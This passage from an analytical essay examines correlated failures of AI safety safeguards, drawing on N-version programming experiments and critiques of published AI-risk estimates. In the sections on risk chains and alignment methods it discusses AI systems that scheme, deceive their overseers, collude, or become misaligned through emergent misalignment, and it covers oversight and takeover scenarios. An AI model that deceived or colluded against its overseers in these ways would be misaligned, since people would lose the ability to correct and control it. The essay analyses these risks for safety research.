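In another of their examples, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and only 10% of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. A designer who assumed independence would use five versions to get the probability of failure below one in a billion, but would actually need seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee chose these values themselves because they had no data on how difficulty really varies. Still, the example shows that hard inputs can raise the number of versions needed even when most programs handle them correctly.

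Their systems fail when most of the versions fail, so redundancy reaches its limit sooner than in the earlier calculation. An input that more than half of programmers would get wrong will defeat a majority vote among many versions almost every time. In one of their examples, no number of versions gets the failure rate below 5 in a million. In another, seven versions do better than any larger number, because adding more makes a wrong majority more likely. If safety from AI needed most safeguards to work, a failure rate of 80% in hard worlds would similarly keep the risk close to 20%, however many safeguards there were.

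The experiment that made the problem famous came out a year later. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

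Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the software blog Shape of Code, gives the number expected under independence as about 127. Knight and Leveson calculated that the total was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected under independence, and rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

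The shared mistakes were often subtle. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from both universities shared faults, so the cause wasn't one teacher or one course. Even the student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

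Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper says that its result may not extend to other programs and does not show that N-version programming never works. A review of this research, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), notes that majority-voting groups of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, though some groups did worse than some single programs.

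Two recent studies repeat the test with AI in place of the students. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, at least two of the 48 failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still helped a lot. Single programs failed 387 times on average and trios failed 131 times, and more than two thirds of the possible trios never failed.

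Shape of Code counted the joint failures for each language and found 424 in Python, 424 in Rust and 426 in Pascal. If those figures come from the same data as the total of 429, at least 416 of the cases must have made two or more programs fail in every language. The theory predicts this if a small set of inputs is hard for everyone. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity caused none of theirs, but the calculation is the same whether the difficulty lies in the problem or in its description.

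A larger study found that AI models gain even less from voting. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. This is a reason to doubt that copies of an AI system checking one another's work would catch nearly as many errors as their separate error rates suggest.

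These experiments show that keeping teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent. Two safeguards may still fail in the same worlds even if different people developed them in different places without copying. The experiments don't measure how strongly alignment and governance are correlated. They involve small programs with one correct answer, all written from one document, and a treaty has much less in common with a monitoring system than two Pascal programs have with each other.

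Knight and Leveson also suggest that shared faults might be the most likely to survive testing, because compilers and ordinary tests catch the unusual mistakes. Littlewood similarly worries that work on each hardware component might not reduce the shared part of the risk. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper from the same research centre, examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version better but may make the versions' remaining failures more alike.

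The worked example shows how misleading such progress could be. Suppose developers improve their safeguards so each fails 1% of the time in easy worlds instead of 10%, while the failure rate in hard worlds stays the same. The average failure rate falls from 24% to 16.8%. Assuming independence, the chance that all four safeguards fail drops from 0.33% to 0.08%, but the true chance stays at 8.2% because almost all of the risk comes from hard worlds.

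### Different methods, different hard worlds

So far every safeguard has found the same worlds hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. They consider teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, so that an input that is difficult for one method may be easy for another. The formula for two safeguards, A and B, becomes:

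P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of their difficulties

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same cases. If each world is equally hard for A and B, the covariance equals the variance, and the formula is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the worlds that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two safeguards then do better than if they were independent.

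Suppose that one safeguard fails 80% of the time in worlds where AI systems hide their faults, and 10% of the time otherwise. Another fails 80% of the time in worlds where companies are racing each other, and 10% of the time otherwise. Each kind of world has a probability of 20%, and the two never overlap. Each safeguard still fails 24% of the time. Both fail 8% of the time in either kind of hard world and 1% of the time in the remaining 60% of worlds:

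20% × 8% + 20% × 8% + 60% × 1% = 3.8%

This probability is below the 5.8% for independent safeguards and well below the 13.6% for safeguards with the same hard worlds. The result depends on the two kinds of hard world not overlapping. If companies race in exactly the worlds where systems hide their faults, the probability rises to 13.6%.

In practice, it's difficult to show that a covariance is negative. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive estimate, which Littlewood and Miller made from the Knight and Leveson data, and a negative one from another experiment that they call rather contrived. When they wrote, they saw no way to justify assuming a negative value for a real system. They think the correlation is more likely to be positive, but weaker than if both teams had used the same method. So for AI, choosing different kinds of safeguards can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make them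 independent.

### Is "hard" just another word for failure?

Someone could object that the model is circular. Suppose a forecaster defines a hard world as one in which all four safeguards fail. Then the failure rate in hard worlds is 100%, the probability of a hard world is the probability that all four fail, and the calculation only returns the number the forecaster put in.

This is why a hard world is defined by its background conditions and not by the outcome. The claim that safeguards fail more often under those conditions is then factual and could turn out to be false. Suppose the conditions raise each safeguard's failure rate only from 20% to 40%. With a 20% probability of a hard world, each safeguard still fails 24% of the time overall, but all four fail in only 0.64% of worlds. That is about twice the independent figure, compared with 25 times in the original example. Identifying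 a shared condition therefore doesn't show that the correlation matters much unless we also know how much the condition affects each safeguard.

Software researchers can partly avoid the circularity. Eckhardt and Lee define difficulty by how many programs fail, but an experimenter can estimate it from one set of programs and use it to predict the failures of another. Some evidence also suggests that people can recognise difficulty without seeing the failures. Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Nogueira and colleagues worried that a few difficult tests would dominate their results, so they separated tests of boundary conditions from ordinary tests by the kind of input. For AI, nobody has a set of earlier worlds to learn from, so evidence that a condition defeats several safeguards has to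 come from examining how each safeguard works.

The opposite risk is that a forecaster's list of conditions may leave out something the safeguards share. Two alignment methods that both rely on human ratings, for example, would be likely to fail together in a hard world even after we know that it is hard. The safeguards are then not independent within each world, and the true risk is above 8.2%. If the four safeguards in the worked example always failed together in hard worlds, the risk would be about 16%.

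### More than two kinds of world

Assuming only two kinds of world is a simplification, since difficulty could take any value in between. Littlewood treats the continuous case as the realistic one. For two safeguards, the result is the same as long as the average and variance of difficulty are the same, because the formula uses only those two numbers. For more than two, the shape of the distribution also matters.

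Suppose hard worlds come in two equally likely types, one in which safeguards fail 60% of the time and one in which they always fail. The average failure rate in hard worlds is still 80%, and each safeguard's overall failure rate is still 24%. But the probability that all four safeguards fail rises from 8.2% to 11.3%, and for ten safeguards from 2.1% to 10.1%. Splitting a kind of world into harder and easier types with the same average can only raise the probability that every safeguard fails, because the harder type adds more joint failures than the easier type removes. If a forecaster's two kinds of world each cover worlds of varying difficulty, the model understates the risk that every safeguard fails.

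A smooth spread doesn't always make things worse, though. A beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same average and variance as the worked example gives 7.3% for four safeguards, slightly less than the two-world figure, and 3.0% for ten, slightly more. So the model's figure for a few safeguards is fairly robust, but its figure for many depends on how likely the very hardest worlds are, which are the worlds we know least about.

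### Choosing the probabilities

The most serious objection is that the numbers are judgements. In the software case, engineers could check whether a fifth of inputs are hard by running a million tests. The 20% probability of a hard world expresses somebody's uncertainty about which kind of world ours is, and no experiment can check it by sampling worlds because there is only one. The table shows how the result for four safeguards changes with that probability if the failure rates stay at 80% and 10%.

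| Probability of a hard world | Each safeguard fails | All four fail, if independent | All four fail, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 0.03% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 24% | 0.33% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 38% | 2.1% | 16.4% |

In every row, the mixture figure is about 41% of the probability of a hard world, so two people whose estimates of that probability differ by a factor of eight will also differ by a factor of eight on the risk. The model can't settle their disagreement. But someone who can't decide between 5%, 20% and 40% can use the average of the three, which gives the same answer as averaging the three results.

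The failure rate of safeguards in hard worlds matters more than how likely hard worlds are, especially when there are many safeguards. If each safeguard has a 60% chance of failing in a hard world, the overall probability that all four fail is 2.6%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 16.3%. With ten safeguards, the probabilities are 0.12% and 12%, a hundredfold difference. People who argue about the risk from AI might therefore learn more by discussing how often safeguards would fail in a hard world than how likely such a world is.

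Littlewood and colleagues admit that the software models have the same weakness. Estimating how difficult a particular input is would take many independently written versions of the program, but a real project has only two or three. They conclude that the models explain why failures are correlated but can't predict the reliability of a specific system. By that standard, 8.2% is an illustration of how large the effect of shared difficulty can be, not an estimate.

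But assuming independence doesn't avoid these judgements. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't show that programs fail independently at the very high reliability that aircraft software needs, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Eckhardt and Lee point out that engineers who use the independent formula implicitly assume that every input is equally difficult. A forecaster who multiplies the marginal failure rates of AI safeguards similarly assumes that no world is harder than any other, which is a stronger assumption than any in the table. Even if the probability of a hard world is only 1%, with the same failure rates as before, the probability that all four fail is 0.42%, 32 times the independent figure.

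## Have published estimates of AI risk allowed for correlation?

Published estimates of AI risk usually divide the question into steps and multiply their probabilities. This is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. An estimate can therefore use the correct formula and still ignore correlation, if people chose the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

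### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. If neither happens, humanity could still survive through alignment, where the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to do so. The paper's estimates count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, along with extinction.

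Any one of the four routes is enough, so destruction requires all of them to fail:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that the technical one fails) × P(alignment fails, given that both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three fail)

They compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first lands heads, humanity survives and nobody tosses the others. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on. The result depends only on each coin's bias on the occasions when it is tossed.

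The table shows five imaginary forecasters. Each percentage is the chance that a route works if the routes to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
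| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The alignment fan's chances of failure, for example, are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

Their preprint mistakenly states that the strong optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction, 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three. The preprint also gives a range of 24% to 81% for someone who rates every route between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ = 0.316.

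The formula allows for any amount of correlation because its probabilities are conditional, but the numbers people put into it may not. In the earlier example with easy and hard worlds, a forecaster who entered 76%, each safeguard's overall chance of working, in all four columns would get a 0.33% chance of destruction. The correct entries, 76%, 43%, 24% and 21%, give 8.2%.

Three of the five forecasters use the same percentage for every route. For the moderate optimist, this means that oversight would still have a 50% chance of working after science, politics and alignment had all failed. That belief is consistent, but if the routes tend to fail together, it implies that the forecaster gives oversight a better than 50% chance overall. Someone who wrote 50% to express general uncertainty probably didn't mean that.

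Cappelen and colleagues say that each route faces challenges "structurally independent of challenges to other stories", but also that the difficulties with alignment and oversight overlap to some extent. Both must rely on imperfect people and tools, and both must work almost perfectly for a very long time. AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would also be harder to both align and control. These are reasons to give oversight a lower chance of working if alignment has failed than if it has succeeded.

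One of their calculations shows how much correlation could matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus holds. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, the forecaster must think alignment and oversight together have more than a 75% chance of saving humanity in the other 20% of cases. If each has a 60% chance of working in those cases and they are independent, both fail 40% × 40% = 16% of the time, and the total risk is 3.2%. But if oversight works 80% of the time when alignment succeeds and 30% of the time when alignment fails, both fail 40% × 70% = 28% of the time. The total risk is then 5.6%, even though oversight's overall chance of working is still 60%.

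Correlation over time has the opposite effect. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight is unlikely to last because small risks add up over thousands of years, unless they are perfectly correlated. A risk of 0.1% a year, independent from one year to the next, adds up to 63% over a thousand years. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the risk is 1% every year and a 90% chance that it is always zero. The average annual risk is still 0.1%, but the total over a thousand years is only about 10%. Survival requires every year to go well, so correlation between years makes it more likely. Someone who is pessimistic about oversight because of its long time horizon is therefore assuming that the dangers of different periods are mostly independent. Cappelen and colleagues give some reason for this assumption, since they expect new capabilities to keep creating new dangers.

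### When oversight depends on aligned AI

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, accepts the formula but argues that an undecided forecaster is likely to put the wrong numbers into it. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the best tools for overseeing it will probably be other AI systems, which people can trust only if they are aligned. Some kinds of oversight are therefore unavailable when people need oversight most.

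He starts with the moderate optimist's four chances of 50%, which give 6.25%. He then divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two kinds as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance that it fails rises to 75%:

50% × 50% × 50% × 75% = 9.4%

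Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase. It is actually 50%, because the risk has risen by 3.125 points from 6.25%. (Those 3.125 points are a third of the new figure, which may be where the 33% came from.)

Next he adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning research into powerful AI and so fails if the ban has failed. With three equally likely kinds, only one of which can still work, the chance that oversight succeeds is a third of 50%, or 16.7%, and the chance that it fails is 83.3%. The result is 50% × 50% × 50% × 83.3% = 10.4%.

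The first of these steps is inconsistent. Grossi assumes that if AI is aligned, oversight by AI is certain to work. Alignment has a 50% chance in his example, so oversight by aligned AI would have a 50% chance too. That is already the full 50% he gives to oversight of every kind, so oversight would never work without alignment, and the chance of destruction would be 12.5%. To get his 9.4%, we have to assume that aligned AI makes oversight work only half the time, and that the other methods work 25% of the time whether or not alignment succeeds.

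Grossi's addition of a third kind is less convincing, because few people would count a ban as a form of oversight. Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as a way of surviving once extremely powerful systems exist, so a forecaster who understood the definition would not have included bans in the 50%. The result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. With ten equally likely kinds of oversight, nine of which need aligned AI, the same reasoning gives 11.9%. Grossi notes that his argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer any of them, and that this rule is controversial.

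The overlap can at most double the moderate optimist's figure, because even if oversight never worked without alignment, the other three routes would all fail only 12.5% of the time. A larger increase would require the first three routes to be correlated too. If each of the four had a 50% overall chance of working and they always failed together, the risk would be 50%.

Grossi describes his starting figures of 50% as conditional on the failure of the previous layers. If they were, they would already account for the overlap between layers, and he would have nothing to correct. Because he changed them after noticing that oversight depends on alignment, they must have been closer to marginal probabilities.

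Grossi also argues that trying for one route can change the chances of another. If governments restrict AI research and the restrictions eventually collapse, safety researchers may have lost years of funding, and the powerful AI that appears may have developed mainly by improving itself, so oversight is less likely to work than if nobody had attempted a ban. The formula uses the chance that oversight works if there is no lasting ban. That combines worlds where nobody tried a ban with worlds where one collapsed, so a forecaster has to decide how likely each is before giving a single number.

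### Routes that nobody listed

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, raises a different problem with the list of four routes. If people could survive in some other way, the chance that all four fail is higher than the chance of destruction. He gives the example of a future with many superhuman AI systems, none of them aligned or under human control, that prevent one another from taking over. In a somewhat similar way, no human being has destroyed humanity so far because nobody can do it alone and large groups with that aim find it hard to coordinate.

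Dung concludes that estimates of this kind give an upper bound on the risk. The traditional method, which describes particular ways AI could cause a catastrophe, leaves out other ways and so gives a lower bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they are willing to add a future with many competing systems as a fifth route. But they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. You can list reasons your friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Your friend might stay away for some other reason, but it would be strange if that happened often. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because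 we have seen many people miss parties and know why they do, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

The total is an upper bound only if the conditional probabilities are right. If forecasters have used marginal probabilities instead, and the routes tend to fail together, the total could be too low even though it leaves out some routes to survival. For example, if an unlisted route would save humanity in 20% of the cases where the other four fail, the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk falls to 5%. But if Grossi's 9.4% is the better starting point, the same correction gives 7.5%, which is above the supposed upper bound of 6.25%.

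It is hard to say what chance an unlisted route should have. Grossi points out that adding a single category of "other ways to survive" with a 50% chance of success halves the risk to 3.1%, but if the category contained four separate routes with a 50% chance each, the risk would fall to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing the number. Shared difficulty at least suggests that the chance should be modest. By the time humanity needed an unlisted route, four others would have failed, and those failures would be strong evidence that we are in a hard world. Someone who thinks an unforeseen solution usually turns up in ordinary circumstances should therefore be less confident that one would turn up in these.

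### A survey that separated people's answers

The best-known chain of steps towards catastrophe is in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which has six premises: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use; (4) some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) losing control is an existential catastrophe.

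Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises. Their product was about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%. In his argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so if the premises tend to be true together, multiplying their marginal probabilities would give too low a figure.

In 2022, an analyst with a background in health economics used a similar chain to argue that the risk was much lower than most people in the field believed. The analyst was competing for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable fund seeking arguments against its own estimates. The Fund estimated a 15% chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if someone built human-level AI, and said it would consider a drop to 3% a major change.

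Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave probabilities for six steps, assuming that human-level AI had been invented. The analyst then simulated 5,000 estimates, each time choosing a respondent at random for each step and multiplying the six answers together. Just over half of the results were below 3%. Their simple mean was 9.6%, while their geometric mean, calculated from odds and converted back to a probability, was approximately 1.6%.

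The low results occur because one small number makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that, even if it is 100%. If one respondent in ten gives a very low answer to each question, a random selection of six answers will often include at least one very low answer.

However, picking each answer separately assumes that someone who gives a high answer to one question is no more likely to give a high answer to the next. Suppose there are only two respondents. One gives six answers of 10%, which multiply to one in a million, and the other gives six answers of 99%, which multiply to 94%. The average of the two results is 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every combination contains at least one 10%.

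A reader of the essay raised this objection, and another suggested a test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers together and compare the results. The analyst did so:

| | Geometric mean | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers picked separately | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Some respondents left questions blank, so the rows would differ slightly even without any correlation. But the simple mean nearly doubles, to a little above the Fund's original 15%. The analyst accepted that ignoring correlation might roughly halve the estimate, and considered this tolerable when people's answers differed by a factor of ten or more.

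The simple mean of the separately picked answers can be calculated without a simulation. With enough samples, it equals the product of the average answers to each question, which the analyst later calculated as 9.7%. This differs from 17.3% mostly because the answers are correlated. With two questions, the difference would be the covariance of the answers, just as the error from assuming that two safeguards fail independently is the covariance of their difficulty.

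### Which average is a fair bet?

The choice of average mattered more than the correlation. The simple mean is six or seven times the geometric mean in both rows of the table. The prize was for changing the probability at which the Fund should be willing to bet.

A critic of the essay, who worked for the foundation behind the Fund, offered a test with two coins. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they toss a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time, and if it lands tails, they toss one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second toss lands heads is 50%, the simple mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two chances don't add up to 100%.

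This example doesn't quite refute the essay, because the analyst took the geometric mean of the odds, not of the probabilities. The geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is 1 to 1, or 50%, so the method gives the right answer, but only because the two coins are mirror images. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, while the true chance is 25%. The critic imagined a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At 25%, the bet earns $5 on average, but someone who believed the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 and would turn it down.

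Another reader found a contradiction in the results, which included both an overall risk of 1.6% and a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% ≈ 2.7% to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

There are reasonable arguments for using the geometric mean of odds to combine several forecasters' estimates of the same thing, and the critic agreed with them. The analyst defended the choice on those grounds, while accepting that there was a case for the simple mean. But the essay also treated the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, and averaging over possible worlds requires the simple mean, as in a mixture model.

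The method came from a 2018 study by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of why we see no alien civilisations, where it makes better sense. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so seeing none shouldn't surprise us. The study needed the probability that the number is zero, which an average number can't provide. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so the average is the overall risk. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

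The 1.6% was also sensitive to a few answers. When the analyst removed the most extreme ones, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Nearly all the respondents had given a risk higher than 1.6%. The table's best summary of what people in the field believed is 17.3%, because it is the average of the total risks implied by individual respondents' answers.

### Correlated opinions and correlated facts

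That figure includes the correlation between people's answers, which is different from correlation between the events they were asked about. Suppose that half of the people in a survey are gloomy and give a 30% chance both to a serious earthquake in Japan next year and to a large bank failure in Brazil. The other half are cheerful and give both a 10% chance. The answers are perfectly correlated, but the events are unrelated. If the two groups differ only in temperament, the best estimate from the survey is 20% for each event and 20% × 20% = 4% for both. Averaging each person's probability that both happen (9% for the gloomy half and 1% for the cheerful half) would give 5%, which is too high.

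Facts can also be correlated when opinions are not. If a hundred forecasters all believed in the easy and hard worlds of the earlier example, they would all give each of two safeguards a 24% chance of failing. Because their answers would be identical, a survey would find no correlation between them, even though every forecaster thinks the two safeguards tend to fail together. Researchers would discover this only by asking how likely the second safeguard was to fail if the first had failed, which the forecasters would put at 57%.

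A survey can account for correlated facts by asking people to assume that the earlier steps have happened, provided they really imagine this. The correlation between different people's answers adds something only if it reflects a disagreement about some shared condition. Suppose half the respondents think today's alignment methods will keep working on much more capable systems, and so give low answers to every question, while the other half think the methods will stop working and give high answers. Someone who can't tell which half is right can treat each half as describing a possible world with a 50% probability, in which case it is correct to keep each person's answers together. Mixing answers from different people creates imaginary respondents who think the methods will keep working when they answer one question and will stop working when they answer the next.

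It is hard to tell whether the 2022 respondents were more like those in the first survey or the last. The analyst found somewhat more correlation between their answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the question of whether alignment is hard. This fits disagreement about a shared condition slightly better than general pessimism, which should affect all the answers. But more of the correlations were positive than negative, which the analyst saw as some evidence of a general tendency to optimism or pessimism.

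A single estimate from each person also doesn't show how they think the risk varies across possible worlds. One reader of the essay imagined a respondent who thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and another who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both would put the risk at 50%, but only the second believes in a shared difficulty that makes safeguards fail together.

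### Estimates that include dependence

Risk modellers' standard tool for representing dependence is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a point, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the state of its causes. The mixture model with easy and hard worlds is a very simple Bayesian network, with an arrow from the difficulty of the world to each safeguard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that simpler models often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated, and that Bayesian networks can represent the connections those models miss.

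Allowing for correlation requires estimating more probabilities. Four safeguards require four failure probabilities if they are independent. If they all depend on one shared condition, they require up to nine, which are the probability of the condition and each safeguard's failure rate with and without it. If their failures can be correlated in any way, they require fifteen. This last number roughly doubles with each additional safeguard, and most of the probabilities would be about situations that nobody has ever seen.

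*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses such a network to combine estimates for the different ways an incident could happen, accounting for causes that several of them share. It estimates the probability of at least one incident in a year and the expected harm, but not existential risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also uses a network, but a simplified one that gives only the overall chance that a cyberattack succeeds, not the chance that an attacker who succeeds at one stage will succeed at another. Where a stage needs several techniques, the model multiplies their expected chances of success. This could underestimate the risk if some attackers are much better than others. For example, if half of all attackers succeed at any technique 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is 50%, and multiplying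 gives a 25% chance of succeeding at two techniques. The true chance is (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41%, because skilled attackers tend to succeed at both.

Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), turned Carlsmith's argument about existential risk into a Bayesian network. Its *Discussion* chapter answers the objection that such networks ignore correlations. One remedy is to add a variable for a hidden common cause, such as the culture of AI research, which might affect both how quickly capabilities advance and how much companies invest in safety. Another is to use a copula, a function that specifies how several quantities depend on each other without changing their marginal probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also recommends copulas for cases where one failure makes others more likely, such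 as failures across many AI agents. Both remedies make an assumption about dependence explicit, so people can dispute it, but neither provides evidence of how strong the dependence is.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) deals with one shared condition more directly. He estimates the risk of AI takeover separately for five situations that differ in how much political will and effort goes into safety. His estimate rises from 7% in the most favourable situation to 75% in the least favourable, where there is almost no dedicated effort. Because political will affects many safeguards at once, estimating the risk separately at each level avoids having to multiply the safeguards' individual failure rates. The overall risk is then the average of the five figures, weighted by how likely each situation is. Someone who considered only the two extremes and thought them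 equally likely would put it at 41%.

A forecaster might also add recovery after a disaster to the chain of safeguards. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat recovery separately from prevention, but warn that this doesn't make the two independent, because the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. They give no probabilities. If we give recovery a 50% chance of success and add it to the moderate optimist's four routes, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%, but only if recovery would still have that chance after those institutions had failed.

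## Do difficult alignment and fast AI progress go together?

A Bayesian network can link the speed of AI progress to the success of alignment, but somebody has to decide how strong the link is. Its strength depends partly on what "fast" means. It could mean that new generations of AI follow one another within weeks, that each generation is far more capable than the last even if companies release them no more often than now, or that AI ends up far beyond human ability, whether that takes months or decades.

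"Difficult" is ambiguous too. It can mean that alignment requires a lot of work, or that developers are unlikely to finish that work in the time they have. The optimistic premise is that they will finish in time, so a shortage of time can make it false without increasing the work required.

### How speed could defeat alignment methods

Fast progress could leave too little time for the trial-and-error loop that Wentworth describes. Suppose engineers take four months to find a fault, change the training and test the result. They can complete three rounds on each generation if a new one arrives every year, but not even one if a new one arrives every three months. A late correction is still useful if it also works on the successor, so lack of time does the most harm if each generation has new faults or old corrections stop working.

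When AI systems supervise each other, the size of each increase in capability matters more than how quickly the increases happen. People may be unable to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are, so some researchers propose using a slightly weaker AI to train or check a stronger one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that repeats this many times. Developers first establish that one AI agent is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. That agent helps them align and assess the next, and each new agent helps with the one after it, up to systems far beyond human ability. The plan assumes that the gap between neighbouring agents stays small enough for each to do the research its successor requires. If one generation jumps too far ahead, its predecessor may approve work it can't understand.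 A long series of small steps could happen quickly without creating such a gap, as long as the checks are quick too.

Abilities may also generalise further than trained values. An AI with a false belief about engines will design engines that fail, and the failures will correct the belief. Nothing similar corrects a mistaken goal, because a system can pursue it competently in situations its training never covered. AI would eventually reach the same situations through gradual progress, so this problem makes alignment hard at any speed. It would be linked to fast progress only if both had a shared cause. For example, if training suddenly produced a general problem-solving ability, many skills might improve at once without a matching improvement in values.

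That shared cause is a conjecture, and values sometimes generalize widely too. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in many unrelated areas. This effect, called emergent misalignment, suggests that a disposition can spread far beyond the situations that produced it, though the disposition in this case was a bad one.

### Seven methods under seven conditions

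Dung and Mai's ratings cover two of these mechanisms, along with the safety tax. They rate seven methods under seven conditions: nobody will pay the safety tax, capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, systems deceive their overseers from early in development, AI systems collude, emergent misalignment occurs, checking work is not much easier than doing it, and alignment training generalises in dangerous ways. A rating of "fails" means that the condition brings a non-negligible chance that the method fails. One of the methods is representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal patterns that represent a concept such as honesty and alter them.

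| Method | Tax refused | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI ratings | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weaker supervisor | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
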